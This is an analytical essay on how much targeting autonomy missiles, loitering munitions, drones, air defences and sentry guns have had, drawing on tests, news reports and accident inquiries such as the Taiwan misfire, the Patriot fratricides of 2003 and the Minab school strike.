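From the early 1980s, the US Navy also had an anti-ship Tomahawk. It could fly several times as far as a Harpoon, well beyond the firing ship's horizon, but the crew gave up another part of the decision. A Harpoon normally looks for a ship close to where somebody has just seen one, while the anti-ship Tomahawk might arrive half an hour after the last report and then have to fly a search pattern until its radar found something.

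If an enemy cruiser and four merchant ships of about the same size are inside the search area, and the missile attacks the first large ship it finds, it will hit the cruiser one time in five, even if every part works perfectly. To improve those odds, the Navy needed either a more recent report of the cruiser's position or a seeker that could tell a cruiser from a freighter, and at that range it often had neither.

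Defense Media Network's *LRASM* says the radar seekers of the Harpoon and the anti-ship Tomahawk used crude logic and attacked whatever they found. It adds that, more than once during the Cold War, anti-ship missiles missed their targets or followed decoys and then hit other vessels.

The Navy withdrew the anti-ship Tomahawk in the 1990s without ever firing it in combat. The collapse of the Soviet Union was part of the reason, since the missile was built to attack Soviet warships far out at sea, where commanders might have accepted some risk to other ships in a war. Without that enemy, they were more likely to fight in busy waters such as the Gulf, where few would have trusted a missile to search for its own target. It is hard to say how much each reason mattered. But this history goes against the argument for armed robot guards, because the Navy gave up the version that searched for its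 own target.

### Tomahawk in the 1991 Gulf War

The land-attack Tomahawk was first used in combat in January 1991, against Iraq. Planners chose every target, leaving no more of that decision to the missile than the V-1's crews had. Accuracy, however, had improved from miles to metres.

The Pentagon told Congress in a 1992 report that 282 of 288 missiles launched, or 98%, went on to cruise flight. That rate was in line with the almost perfect test firings of the two years before the war. But a missile that reaches cruise flight can still crash, be shot down or miss its target.

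In 1997 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a review of the air campaign. The office compared what the Pentagon and the manufacturers had claimed for the Tomahawk and other weapons with the best data it could find, and concluded that many of the claims were overstated, misleading or impossible to verify. It drew on a joint study by the Center for Naval Analyses and the Defense Intelligence Agency, which had estimated the percentage of Tomahawks that hit their targets. Censors removed that percentage from the public version, which shows only that it was lower than the early claims.

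The auditors were also working from poor evidence. Analysts mostly judged hits from photographs taken afterwards, and if two missiles and a bomb had struck the same building, the photographs might not show which had done the damage. Terrain matching needs hills, so planners struggled to find good routes across flat desert to some targets. Peacetime tests had not prepared anyone for this because the testers had chosen routes where the system would work.

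### Harpy

Israel Aerospace Industries developed the Harpy to destroy air-defence radars. It is a loitering munition, a weapon that circles over an area, searches for a target and then dives onto it. A ground crew chooses the area and launches the Harpy from a truck. The weapon detects radar signals, compares them with a stored list of enemy types and attacks a radar that matches. If the radar switches off, the Harpy can break off its dive and go back to searching.

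The pilot in Horowitz's example believed that a particular radar lay ahead of him. A Harpy crew may only suspect that there are radars in the area, without knowing how many or where. The weapon determines whether there is a radar to attack, which one to attack and when.

This probably works for the Harpy because its targets are so distinctive. Air-defence radars emit signals that few other machines produce, and hardly any civilians own one. That reduces false alarms, although the radar could still be on top of a school, as in Horowitz's example.

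There is little public evidence of how the Harpy has performed in war. Azerbaijan used the Harop, a related weapon, extensively against Armenian forces in 2016 and 2020. But the Harop carries a camera, and an operator normally picks the target, so its successes are weak evidence of how well the Harpy picks targets on its own.

### The LRASM test of August 2013

In 2009 DARPA and the US Navy began work on the Long Range Anti-Ship Missile, or LRASM. It was meant to find the right vessel far from the ship or aircraft that launched it, which the anti-ship Tomahawk could not do. The designers took an existing land-attack missile, the JASSM-ER, and gave it new sensors. Artie Mabbett, who managed the programme for DARPA, told FlightGlobal that they had taken a missile that followed waypoints and "added brains to it". Before the first launch, engineers spent months flying the sensors over the sea,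 mostly on a business jet, to collect data.

On 27 August 2013, a B-1 bomber released the first LRASM prototype off the coast of southern California. DARPA's *Anti-Ship Missile Prototype Successfully Conducts First Solo Test Flight* (2013) reports that the missile followed a pre-planned route and switched to autonomous guidance about halfway. It then detected a moving, unmanned ship 260 feet long and steered itself to the chosen spot on it. The warhead was inert, and a Navy fighter followed the missile throughout the flight.

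Defense Media Network gives a fuller account, in which three ships were moving in the test area. The testers had stacked cargo containers on them to make them look like naval escorts and fitted them with transmitters that imitated enemy signals. The missile detected all three by these signals and identified its assigned target. It then locked on with an infrared camera and struck within a few feet of the programmed point. Mabbett said the missile had engaged only the ship "we had told it to".

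People had therefore set the route, the target ship and the point to hit on it. The missile located the ships itself and identified which one matched its instructions. Public accounts do not cover how the testers specified the target ship. If each of the three ships sent out a different signal and the missile had the target's signal stored, identifying it was fairly easy. It would have been harder if the signals were alike and the missile had to rely on the ships' appearance.

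The press made the test sound more dramatic. In *Fearing Bombs That Can Pick Whom to Kill*, a New York Times article, Markoff (2014) wrote that pilots directed the missile at first, that it cut off contact with them halfway, and that it then "decided which of three ships to attack". That last description is fair if "decided" means "worked out", but it suggests that any of the three ships would have been an acceptable target. Pilots probably didn't steer the missile at first, since both DARPA and Defense Media Network describe a route programmed in advance.

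Rivezzo writes in *B-1 conducts first live-fire test of anti-ship missile*, an Air Force account, that the main aim was to check that the missile separated cleanly from the bomber and flew as planned. DARPA likewise describes the hit as going beyond the primary objectives, although Mabbett said the purpose was to stress the sensors. Whatever the purpose, the test could not show whether the missile would have left a ferry or tanker alone, because all three ships represented enemy ships.

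### Why officials call it semi-autonomous

The Pentagon bases its case on its own definition of an autonomous weapon, which depends on who selected the target. According to Mabbett, the testers selected one ship and the missile found it. The missile searched automatically, but a Harpoon's radar does too, and few people call the Harpoon an autonomous weapon.

Critics such as the physicist Mark Gubrud, who has campaigned against autonomous weapons, reply that the missile is autonomous while it searches for the enemy fleet. Nobody is watching during the search, and software determines which object is the target. An officer can select a ship from a list, but that won't protect the people on another ship if the software mistakes it for the target.

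Both sides describe the August test accurately. They disagree more about how the Navy would use the missile in a war, which depends on what the crew loads into it. Hindustan Times' *US B-2 bombers equipped with LRASM* reports that the missile sorts what it finds using a stored library of targets. Defense Media Network says LRASM should be able to hit specific types of enemy ship in crowded waters, possibly even an individual ship. Like other anti-ship missiles, it could therefore count as semi-autonomous on one mission and autonomous on the next.

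The manufacturer has added to the confusion by describing LRASM's autonomy in different ways. Lockheed Martin (2013) called the missile "autonomous" in a press release. An executive told Air & Space Forces Magazine that it would fly to a pre-set area and look for its specific target autonomously, but the magazine also reported that the company's programme manager spoke of "man-in-the-loop" guidance in the final stage. Lockheed's product page, *LRASM*, now describes the missile as "navigating semi-autonomously to the target". These phrases may refer to different modes or different stages of the flight, and a buyer or legislator would need to know which.

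A person can still intervene for at least part of the flight. An Air Force major told Rivezzo that the data link gave crews the chance to "fire and change your mind". In the second test, in November 2013, the missile received target updates over the link before switching to autonomous guidance. But the Navy wanted LRASM partly because an enemy might jam such links, so crews could lose that chance in the kind of war the missile is for.

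### How much six successes prove

DARPA's *LRASM Prototype Scores 2nd Successful Flight Test* (2013) reports that the first two tests met all their objectives. Defence Blog's *Lockheed Martin's long range anti-ship missile marks sixth successful flight mission* reports that Lockheed was claiming six successful flights in a row by the time it tested a missile in its production form, though the company counted the flights itself and used its own standard of success.

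If the count is right, the six successes are good evidence that the missile usually works, but weak evidence that it fails less than, say, one time in a hundred. A missile that fails one time in five would still have a 26% chance of getting through six flights without a failure, and one that fails four times in ten would have about a 5% chance. Most weapons programmes have similarly limited evidence, because each test destroys an expensive missile.

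The calculation also assumes that the six flights resembled the conditions that matter, and flight tests seldom do. The testers know where the target is, they have cleared the range of other shipping, and they pick a day when the aircraft and cameras can fly. Engineers have good reasons for this, since testing whether a missile ignores ferries by sending it near a real one would endanger the people aboard. Carrying the sensors on an aircraft over busy shipping lanes avoids that danger and can produce thousands of sightings for the price of one missile. Such flights would provide far more evidence about misidentification than the hits do, but little about their results is public.

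### Drones and missiles in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has produced far more firings than any test programme. In April 2022 Ukraine sank the *Moskva*, the flagship of Russia's Black Sea Fleet. Ukrainian and American officials said two Neptune missiles had hit her, while Russia blamed a fire on board. The Neptune is an anti-ship missile with a traditional radar seeker, and very little civilian traffic was in that part of the sea at the time. Ukraine has also fired British and French Storm Shadow missiles at bridges, depots and headquarters. Near the target, the Storm Shadow compares an infrared picture with a stored one, so it is one of the weapons that find a place.

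More recently, both armies have fitted some small attack drones with terminal guidance software to deal with lost video links. A pilot with a video headset usually flies the drone all the way to its target, but jamming, or a hill between drone and pilot, tends to cut the picture in the last few hundred metres, when the drone is low and close to the enemy. With the software, the pilot marks a vehicle on the screen, and the drone stays pointed at it after the link fails.

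In this arrangement the pilot still chooses the target, seconds before the strike, and the software only takes over the pursuit. People in the Ukrainian drone industry have claimed that such software raises the share of drones that hit from 10–20% to 70–80%. These figures come from sellers and users and were gathered without controlled comparison, and pilots may well save the drones with this software for clearer shots. A large improvement is still plausible, because the jamming that the software overcomes is so common.

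Those percentages measure whether the drone hit what the pilot marked. They don't account for cases where he marked the wrong vehicle, or where the software switched from a tank to the van beside it and the video ended before anyone could see the change. The strike on the gas station in Zaporizhzhia suggests that some drones now do more than pursue a target the pilot has marked.

### The Swedish demonstration of January 2026

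In January 2026, the Swedish company Scaleout Systems showed a more independent drone at a winter demonstration held by the arms maker BAE Systems Bofors. Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* reports that after someone pressed a button to start the mission, the drone searched the ground for about 200 seconds, then located and ranked possible targets. It flew to the top-ranked one, an armoured engineering vehicle, and dropped an explosive. The mission took less than 320 seconds and needed no radio link, though a pilot stood by to take over.

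The Swedish drone ranked the vehicles itself, which is a step beyond the tracking software on most Ukrainian drones, where the pilot compares the vehicles he can see and marks one. People had still chosen the kind of target, because the mission parameters they set called for an armoured engineering vehicle, but the drone selected the individual vehicle. A guard robot would do something close to this under a rule to stop anyone carrying a rifle.

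The evidence comes from the companies, which have a product to promote. Their timings show that the system is fast, but not how often it ranks the wrong object first. Nobody has published a count of failed attempts or said whether the test ground held any civilian vehicles. A tracked military vehicle in the snow is also one of the easiest targets to recognise. In a separate test in February, also in the snow, Scaleout ran its software on a small computer that hobbyists can buy. Tom's Hardware notes that the system has so far received no NATO order and has not been used in combat.

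### LRASM and the war with Iran

As of early October 2026, there appears to be no public confirmation that anyone has fired LRASM in combat, including in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. TWZ's *U.S. Striking Iranian Navy Ships With Ballistic Missiles* reports that American forces destroyed 50 Iranian naval vessels in the first ten days. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff named the weapons only in general terms, such as artillery, bombers and missiles launched from the sea. Army Recognition inferred that LRASM was one of the two most plausible weapons behind the strike on the *Shahid Bagheri*, Iran's drone carrier.

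The other candidate was a new anti-ship version of the Tomahawk, an idea the Navy dropped in the 1990s and has since revived. Army Recognition's *U.S. Navy's USS Spruance destroyer fires new Maritime Strike Tomahawk missile* says the new version reached early operational use in 2025. A photograph from the first day of the war shows a destroyer launching a Tomahawk in the black coating associated with the new version. The destroyer was firing at land targets in support of the campaign, and no report says that missile was aimed at a ship.

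The new Tomahawk can receive updates on its target's position while in flight, which leaves it a much smaller area to search. If the last report is five minutes old rather than thirty, a ship at 30 knots can be anywhere in a circle of about 67 square kilometres rather than 2,400. The smaller circle will contain fewer other ships for the missile to choose from. As long as the link works, people and their sensors again do most of the searching.

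Business Standard's *US deploys bulk of stealthy long-range missiles for Iran conflict* cites an unnamed source who said American forces used more than 1,000 JASSM-ERs, close relatives of LRASM, in the first four weeks of the conflict. That suggests the airframe the two missiles share is reliable enough for commanders to keep choosing it. But the figure doesn't show how many missiles hit their targets, and the JASSM-ER attacks targets on land and lacks LRASM's added sensors for finding ships.

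Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Navy asks Lockheed Martin for artificial intelligence (AI) to double the range* (2025) describes a longer-range LRASM that will use AI to tell targets apart and coordinate attacks. Results from the 2013 prototype would not automatically apply to a missile with different software, even if they were all public.

The latest publicised firing was in an exercise on 27 June 2026, when a B-2 bomber launched an LRASM at the *Juneau*, a retired American amphibious ship, inside a military range in the Philippine Sea (D'Urso, 2026, *B-2 Spirit Stealth Bomber Employs AGM-158C LRASM in SINKEX*). The Air Force had not previously disclosed that the B-2 could carry the missile. A Japanese submarine also fired a torpedo at the ship during the exercise.

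## Accident reports of weapons that hit the wrong target

On 11 December 1988, during an exercise off Hawaii, a US Navy pilot fired a Harpoon missile with a dummy warhead at a target vessel. An Indian merchant ship, the *Jagvivek*, had sailed into the range, apparently without receiving the Navy's warning to shipping. The missile's radar locked on to the merchant ship instead, and the impact killed one of its crew.

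Accident investigators try to find out where an error began, which hit rates from tests and combat don't show. In some accidents, people chose a valid target but the missile's seeker found something else. In others, the missile hit what it was sent to hit, but people had the wrong target or bad data about it. Automatic defences have also misclassified aircraft, broken down or confused their crews. Some accidents involve more than one of these failures.

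### When the seeker takes the wrong object

Twelve men died when two Argentine Exocets hit the merchant ship *Atlantic Conveyor* in May 1982. The missiles had apparently been heading towards a British frigate, which fired chaff, and then homed in on the merchant ship, which had none. They hit the wrong target only in the sense that the pilots had wanted to hit an aircraft carrier. The *Atlantic Conveyor* was full of helicopters, so it was still a valuable target for Argentina.

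In July 2006 Hezbollah fired missiles at the Israeli corvette *Hanit* off Beirut. One hit the ship and killed four sailors. Another hit the *Moonlight*, a merchant ship much further out, whose Egyptian crew reportedly survived. Hezbollah has not explained how it aimed the missiles, so it is unclear whether the second one ever detected the corvette.

In May 2020, an Iranian frigate hit one of Iran's own support ships, the *Konarak*, during an exercise and killed 19 sailors. The Iranian navy said the *Konarak* had placed a practice target and then stayed too close to it. The navy has not published a full inquiry.

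### The accidental launch in Taiwan

On 1 July 2016 a Taiwanese corvette, the *Chin Chiang*, launched a live anti-ship missile while tied up in harbour. The launch is unusually well documented because the Control Yuan, the branch of Taiwan's government that investigates officials, held 83 interview sessions about it. The Control Yuan's *彈劾案文*, the case for impeaching nine officers, describes the morning almost minute by minute.

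The crew were waiting for examiners who were due to test them that day. Navy rules allowed this test only after a captain had been in command for three months, and the *Chin Chiang*'s captain had taken over on 11 April. A staff officer at fleet headquarters noticed this and removed the ship from the test list, but a clerical mistake put it back on.

At about 6.20 a.m. two sailors fitted simulators to the ship's launch positions 1 and 2. The other two positions, 3 and 4, held live missiles. A launch order can reach a missile only through a connector called a fire plug, so the crew needed two plugs for the simulators and none for the missiles. The captain took all five plugs out of the safe without signing for them and gave them to the weapons officer. The weapons officer released four of them at the request of Chief Petty Officer Chen Ming-hsiu, who believed the examiners would want to see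 every position ready. The crew had a safety card at the missile console with instructions not to connect the plugs unless they meant to fire.

A sailor connected all four plugs. When the console's display failed, Chen had him remove them, which briefly made the live missiles safe. But the sailor left the plugs in the radar room, where Petty Officer Kao Chia-chun found them and reconnected them all.

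The captain left for a meeting at 7.55. By 8.05 the crew had replaced the faulty display. Chen put the console in combat mode to test the circuits, told Kao to enter two imaginary targets, and left to report and get a drink of water. Chen was away for five to seven minutes, leaving Kao, who had slept for about four hours, alone at the console.

Kao decided to practise the launch procedure. He did not notice that the console was still in combat mode, or that the screen showed number 3 as a live missile ready to fire. He chose an attack with two missiles, and the system itself selected numbers 1 and 3, according to the Control Yuan's investigation report (*調查報告*). Kao pressed the launch and confirm keys, and number 3 left the ship at 8.15. He then pressed cancel, but it had no effect.

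About two minutes later, the missile reached the waters where Kao had placed his imaginary targets and hit a fishing boat. The Maritime Executive's *Taiwanese Navy Missile Misfire Hits Fishing Boat* (2016) reports that it went through the boat's superstructure without exploding. It killed the captain, Huang Wen-chung, and injured the three others aboard. Nobody had aimed at the boat, but the missile's seeker presumably detected the boat's echo near the position Kao had entered.

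Several people could have stopped this. The weapons officer could have handed over two plugs instead of four. Chen could have switched the console to training mode or stayed in the room, where the rules required two people for such tests. Kao could have read the screen. The officer in charge while the captain was away could have checked what the missile crew were doing.

The defence ministry's inquiry found a series of oversights by the crew and their superiors (Taipei Times, 2016), and the navy promised to redesign the system to prevent accidental launches. A court later sentenced three of the men to between 14 months and two years in prison (Taipei Times, *Three jailed for deadly missile blunder*, 2017). The Control Yuan put more of the blame on the navy as a whole. The ships had carried the missile for almost six years without a drill manual for it. The examiners' marking sheet had once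 specified simulators and training mode, but later versions were vague. Several officers said they did not really understand the weapon and left it to their petty officers.

The Control Yuan seems right about this, because a navy can't rely on every tired sailor reading every screen. But there is also a reasonable case for blaming the crew, since most other ships that carried the same missile and were given the same poor guidance had used only two plugs.

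### When people or data supply the wrong target

On 17 May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft fired two Exocet missiles at the American frigate *Stark* in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 sailors. The missiles hit the ship the pilot had fired at. Iraq, which was then attacking Iranian shipping, said he had mistaken the frigate for an enemy vessel, but it never let American investigators question him. The US Navy's inquiry focused on the failure to defend the ship. The crew had detected the aircraft but had not set the ship's automatic gun to engage missiles.

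The strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026 killed far more people. The school was very probably hit by an American Tomahawk, and most likely by two. Stewart and Ali report in *Pentagon elevates investigation into Iran school strike* (2026) that Reuters confirmed the location of a video that experts say appears to show a Tomahawk hitting near the school. A preliminary military inquiry found the United States responsible for a Tomahawk strike on the building, according to Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* (2026). Officials who worked on the full inquiry later told reporters there were two missiles. The Pentagon had not released its report by late September, and the US government has not publicly accepted responsibility.

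The Los Angeles Times article *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) puts the death toll at more than 150, including at least 123 children, while Iranian state media have reported that at least 168 children and 14 teachers died.

The school stood on land that was once part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound. Satellite pictures show that by about 2017 it had its own entrance and walls separating it from the compound. A 2018 picture shows a football pitch and play markings on the ground. In 2019 an American analyst recorded changes at the site, but in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the school as a military site. The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* (2026) reports that the Defense Intelligence Agency sent US Central Command, which ran the war, information on the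 building with a code that marked it as a military target. Officers there used the old data to produce the coordinates.

The missiles seem to have flown accurately to a place that people had misidentified, and no public evidence suggests that they went astray. The Tomahawk's designers could do little about the danger of such a mistake.

The inquiry also looked at how the target got through so many reviews. Central Command used Palantir's Maven Smart System, software that combines intelligence from more than 150 sources and helps staff prepare target lists. The officials told Bloomberg that Maven had reduced this work from hours to minutes, and that some staff expected it to flag old or inconsistent information. It is unclear why they expected this. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that nothing shows its software was at fault. The Pentagon had also cut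 Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and nobody from that team reviewed the site.

CNN's sources, however, said the targeting databases carried warnings that some records were out of date, and that senior commanders approved strikes anyway to save time, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. The two accounts can both be true, since a warning in a database may not reach the officer looking at a list in Maven. If staff relied on software to catch old data, better software might help, and Palantir has reportedly added a check for old data since the strike. But better software would not help if commanders saw the warnings and went ahead.

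All of these officials spoke anonymously, and some may have wanted to spread the blame. The outdated record is the best-supported part of the story. Until the Pentagon publishes its findings, it is much harder to judge how much Maven, the staff cuts and the rush to hit more than 1,000 targets in a day contributed.

### When an automatic defence goes wrong

On 3 July 1988, during a fight with Iranian gunboats, the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's combat system, Aegis, had correctly tracked the airliner as it climbed, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them and mistook it for an F-14 fighter. The Navy's inquiry blamed stress and the crew's expectation of an attack. The displays made the mistake harder to catch because they showed altitude only as a number, so an officer had to compare readings to see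 whether an aircraft was climbing.

In October 2007, during a live-fire exercise in South Africa, a 35 mm anti-aircraft gun swung out of its safe arc while firing and killed nine soldiers. Early press reports blamed the gun's computer, but the military's inquiry traced the accident to a broken pin in the mechanism that turned the gun. The soldiers had not been misidentified as a target, so better recognition software would not have saved them.

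#### The Tornado

The Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. One was a British Tornado bomber, hit late on 22 March as it flew back to its base in Kuwait. The American battery that fired on it lacked its own communications equipment and had to talk to headquarters through another battery, so its crew had a poor picture of the other aircraft around them. The British inquiry listed this among the causes as "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working alone, not that it fired without human input.

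Military aircraft carry a transponder that identifies them as friendly by replying to a coded radio signal. The Tornado's transponder was not working, and its crew apparently had no warning that it had failed.

As the aircraft descended, its path matched the Patriot computer's description of an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The description was very broad because it covered missiles from all over the world. The inquiry thought the programmers should have narrowed it to the weapons Iraq was known to have.

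The Patriot crew saw a symbol for a missile coming straight at them. They sent a coded friend-or-foe query and got no reply. The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004) says they had 60 seconds to decide whether to fire. Their rules allowed them to fire in self-defence, and they shot down the Tornado, killing both airmen, Kevin Main and David Williams.

Someone could have intervened at several points before the last minute. With a working link to headquarters, the crew might have learned that a friendly aircraft was on its way home. A warning light might have prompted the pilot to report his position by radio. In the last minute, the crew could have waited, and the inquiry found that the computer would then probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. But waiting meant risking their lives on the chance that the computer was wrong, and they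 had been trained to fire early and trust it.

The British defence minister Ivor Caplin told Parliament that the immediate cause was the battery's misidentification of the aircraft, but that other causes, including the failed transponder, contributed (Caplin, 2004). US Central Command's investigation found that the crew had followed existing procedures, and it found no negligence (*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004). The Patriot crew, whose missile killed two men, seem to have followed their rules, whereas almost everyone involved in the Taiwan accident had broken one.

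#### The Hornet

On 2 April two Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Published reconstructions differ in detail but agree on the outline. Operators saw what looked like an Iraqi ballistic missile coming towards them, probably a false track caused by interference between Patriot radars. Commanders had told crews to keep their launchers on standby after the loss of the Tornado, but the crew were then told to make them ready. The system was set to fire by itself, so it launched as soon as the launchers were ready, although nobody had ordered it to fire.

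The officer who gave the order could first have checked that setting, and the operators could have asked whether any other radar showed the same missile. They had little practice at making such checks. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing that said Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed to track friendly aircraft had "atrophied".

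The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's record in 2005. According to SpaceNews, it concluded that the system had too much autonomy and that its operators should have had a larger part in choosing targets. It also criticised how the system told friend from enemy. The board called that weakness "not exactly a surprise", and Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* quotes the board as puzzled that nobody had ever mustered the will to fix it.

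### Why accident reports give causes but not rates

Investigators work backwards from a wrong hit, and can show that a plug, a database entry or a setting mattered. Working out how often such a factor leads to disaster also requires a count of the times it didn't, which hardly anyone keeps.

The U.S. Army Research Laboratory reported that 18% of the Patriot missile system's engagements in the 2003 Iraq war were against friendly forces, a rate it called unacceptable. Engagements of two friendly aircraft and about nine Iraqi missiles would give that figure. But coalition aircraft flew roughly 41,000 sorties in that war, so Patriots shot down about one friendly flight in 20,000.

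The 18% is the chance that something the Patriot fired at was friendly, while the one in 20,000 is roughly the risk to a friendly crew on each flight. Both figures come from the same two accidents, but they differ widely because friendly aircraft were thousands of times more common than Iraqi missiles. A robot guard at a busy gate would face the same base-rate problem. The second figure is rough, since some flights never came near a Patriot and others passed several. MIT Technology Review reports 40 American batteries and another 22 from coalition nations, more than the Iraqi threat required, and each extra battery added another chance of a mistake.

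Near misses are even harder to count. Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* describes a third incident, in which a Patriot mistakenly tracked another American fighter and the fighter bombed a radar in response. That incident was recorded because the radar was destroyed. The Register (2004) quotes a witness to a different scare, in which a technician from Raytheon, the Patriot's manufacturer, ran in shouting "Don't shoot!" There might have been another inquiry if he had arrived a minute later, but the scare is on record only because someone told a reporter.

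Taiwan's Control Yuan did count some uneventful cases, obtaining figures for 27 earlier tests on twelve ships between January 2014 and June 2016. Ten of the ships drew two plugs, as they should have. The other two drew four or five and connected the extra ones to live missiles. Those two ships took five of the tests without launching a missile, and the examiners passed them, which made a dangerous habit look safer. One weapons officer told investigators that crews had always done it that way and nobody had corrected them. If the investigators had looked only at the morning of the accident, they could have mistaken the habit for one crew's error.

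American forces hit more than 1,000 targets on the first day, and at least one, in Minab, was a school. These figures don't give an error rate, because nobody has published how many of the other target records were out of date, or how many of the other buildings had changed use but happened to be empty.

The incidents in this section are a poor sample because most of them killed people, and most involved armed forces that had to answer to a parliament, a court or the press. Comparing their total with the number of mistakes by soldiers or police would therefore be misleading.

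### Would a human in control have prevented the errors?

People who oppose autonomous weapons often say that a human in control would prevent mistakes like these. To test that claim, the table lists who had control when each weapon struck or fired, and whether closer human control would probably have helped. Whether it would have helped is a judgement about something that did not happen, and some of these judgements could easily be wrong.

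| Case | Deaths | Who had control | Would closer control have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Atlantic Conveyor*, 1982 | 12 | Nobody after launch | Doubtful: Argentina might have hit her anyway |
| *Stark*, 1987 | 37 | The pilot chose the ship | Only if he had identified her first |
| *Vincennes*, 1988 | 290 | The captain and crew | No: they misread correct data |
| *Jagvivek*, 1988 | 1 | Nobody after launch | Yes, with a picture from the seeker and a way to call the missile off |
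| Patriot and Tornado, 2003 | 2 | The battery's crew | Only with more time or information |
| Patriot and Hornet, 2003 | 1 | The crew, with the system set to fire by itself | Perhaps, if someone had questioned the track |
| *Moonlight*, 2006 | None reported | Nobody after launch | Possibly |
| South African gun, 2007 | 9 | The gun's crew | No: a part broke |
| Taiwanese fishing boat, 2016 | 1 | One sailor, until launch | Yes: a second person at the console |
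| *Konarak*, 2020 | 19 | The frigate's crew, until launch | Yes: a check on where she was |
| Minab, 2026 | Over 150 | Planners and commanders | Only with current data or a proper review |

The claim is strongest in cases where a missile searched for a ship by itself. A person watching through the seeker would probably have noticed that the *Jagvivek* was a merchant ship, and nobody had a reason to hurry during an exercise.

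The case for human control is weakest in the accidents that killed the most people. Humans made the decisions at Minab and aboard the *Vincennes*, where the ship's computer held better information than the captain had. On two other ships, human control may even have cost lives. The *Stark*'s automatic gun was not set to engage, and the crew of the *Hanit* had not switched on their automatic defences because Israeli intelligence had not warned them that Hezbollah had anti-ship missiles. Some of the 41 sailors killed on those two ships might have lived if the automatic defences had been active.

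Defenders of human control can reply that they meant control by someone with time, good information and the authority to refuse, and that neither the Patriot crew nor the planners of the Minab strike had all three. This reply is fair and matches what the inquiries recommended. It also makes the defenders' claim hard to refute, because after any accident they can say that the person in charge lacked proper control.

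A second, independent source of information would have helped in several of these cases. The Patriot crew needed a link to headquarters, Kao needed Chen beside him, and the planners at Central Command needed the note that an analyst had written in 2019. A second person who looks at the same screen, or approves a target from the same database, helps much less.

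## Robots that guard borders, bases and ships

The best-known robot guard is the SGR-A1, a sentry gun that the South Korean company Samsung Techwin developed in the 2000s for the border with North Korea. The border runs through the Demilitarized Zone, or DMZ, a strip about 250 kilometres long and four kilometres wide. Sources disagree about whether the gun could fire without an order, though people arguing about killer robots often describe it as a machine that decides for itself whom to shoot. There is no public evidence that it ever shot anyone.

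### South Korea's sentry guns

Velez-Green (2015) reports in *The South Korean Sentry* that the gun has low-light cameras, heat and motion detectors, and software that can spot a person two miles away by day. It can speak a warning and recognise some signs of surrender, such as raised hands. Velez-Green believed it could also select and fire on people by itself, with an operator standing by to switch it off.

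Part of Velez-Green's evidence is a 2007 remark by the head of Samsung's team that a human, not the robot, should make the final decision to shoot. Velez-Green infers that the robot was able to make that decision. This inference is weak, because an engineer could say the same about a gun with no automatic mode. But *Should We Turn the Robots Loose?*, by the US Navy officer Hilliker (2010), also describes two modes, only one of which needs human consent.

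Samsung said in 2010 that the SGR-A1 could not fire automatically. The company had a motive to say so, since the gun was getting bad press. But Human Rights Watch (2012), which campaigns against autonomous weapons and had no reason to protect Samsung, also wrote that the gun fires if a human grants the command. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a broad survey by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, agrees that the gun could reportedly only alert an operator, who then took control. The SGR-A1 probably always waited for a person in practice, but it is still unclear whether it had an automatic mode that nobody used.

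Sources disagree about where the SGR-A1 was used. Army Technology reported a trial in 2010 at a guard post on the southern side of the demilitarized zone (DMZ). According to SIPRI, the army never fielded the gun in the DMZ because the 1953 armistice bars such weapons there. SIPRI adds that the army tried it in Iraq and Afghanistan and had retired it by 2017. Loose wording may explain some of the disagreement, since many South Korean guard posts stand near the DMZ rather than in it. Under either account, the most famous robot border guard may not have gone much beyond trials.

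A second South Korean company, DODAAM, finished a larger gun, the Super aEgis II, in 2010. The original design could carry out every step by itself, including firing. SIPRI reports that prospective buyers worried about mistakes and asked for safeguards, so DODAAM added a mode in which an operator must approve each use of force. The company says all its customers have chosen this mode. Those customers reportedly include Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, which use the gun to protect air bases and other important sites.

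That account comes from the manufacturer and is several years old. StrategyPage (2020) reported that it was unclear whether the gun had ever fired on people in automatic mode, and that DODAAM can change most of the safeguards if a customer asks. Still, the buyers, who would have had to answer for a mistaken shooting, wanted less autonomy than the manufacturer was offering.

### From detection to firing

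The Super aEgis II sentry gun finds and tracks people automatically, but a human operator has to fire it. Suppose a man walks towards an air base at night. The gun's heat camera detects a warm, moving, human-sized shape, the software locks on, and the barrel follows him. A loudspeaker plays a warning to stop. An operator elsewhere watches on a screen and decides what to do. To fire, the operator has to enter a password to unlock the gun and then give the command by hand.

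DODAAM's other two modes change only the last part of this sequence.

| Step | Operator approves | Operator supervises | Nobody supervises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the zone and the mode | Person | Person | Person |
| Detect a human shape | Gun | Gun | Gun |
| Track and aim | Gun | Gun | Gun |
| Warn | Gun or operator | Gun or operator | Gun |
| Decide to fire | Operator, with a password and a command | Gun, unless the operator stops it | Gun |

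In the supervised mode, the gun fires unless an operator stops it. If it warns a man and waits ten seconds before firing, an operator who spends those ten seconds looking at another screen has in effect approved the shot.

The approval mode protects people from false alarms because a person looks at the picture before anyone fires. It is much less effective against missed detections. If the software mistakes a crawling man for a wild boar and raises no alarm, the operator gets no request for approval and may never look at him.

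### Israel, Russia and the United States

Israel began installing remotely fired guns along the Gaza border in 2007. SIPRI describes the system, Sentry Tech, as working like the SGR-A1 in its approval mode. Sensors alert an operator, who takes control, speaks to the person detected through the gun's audio equipment and decides whether to fire.

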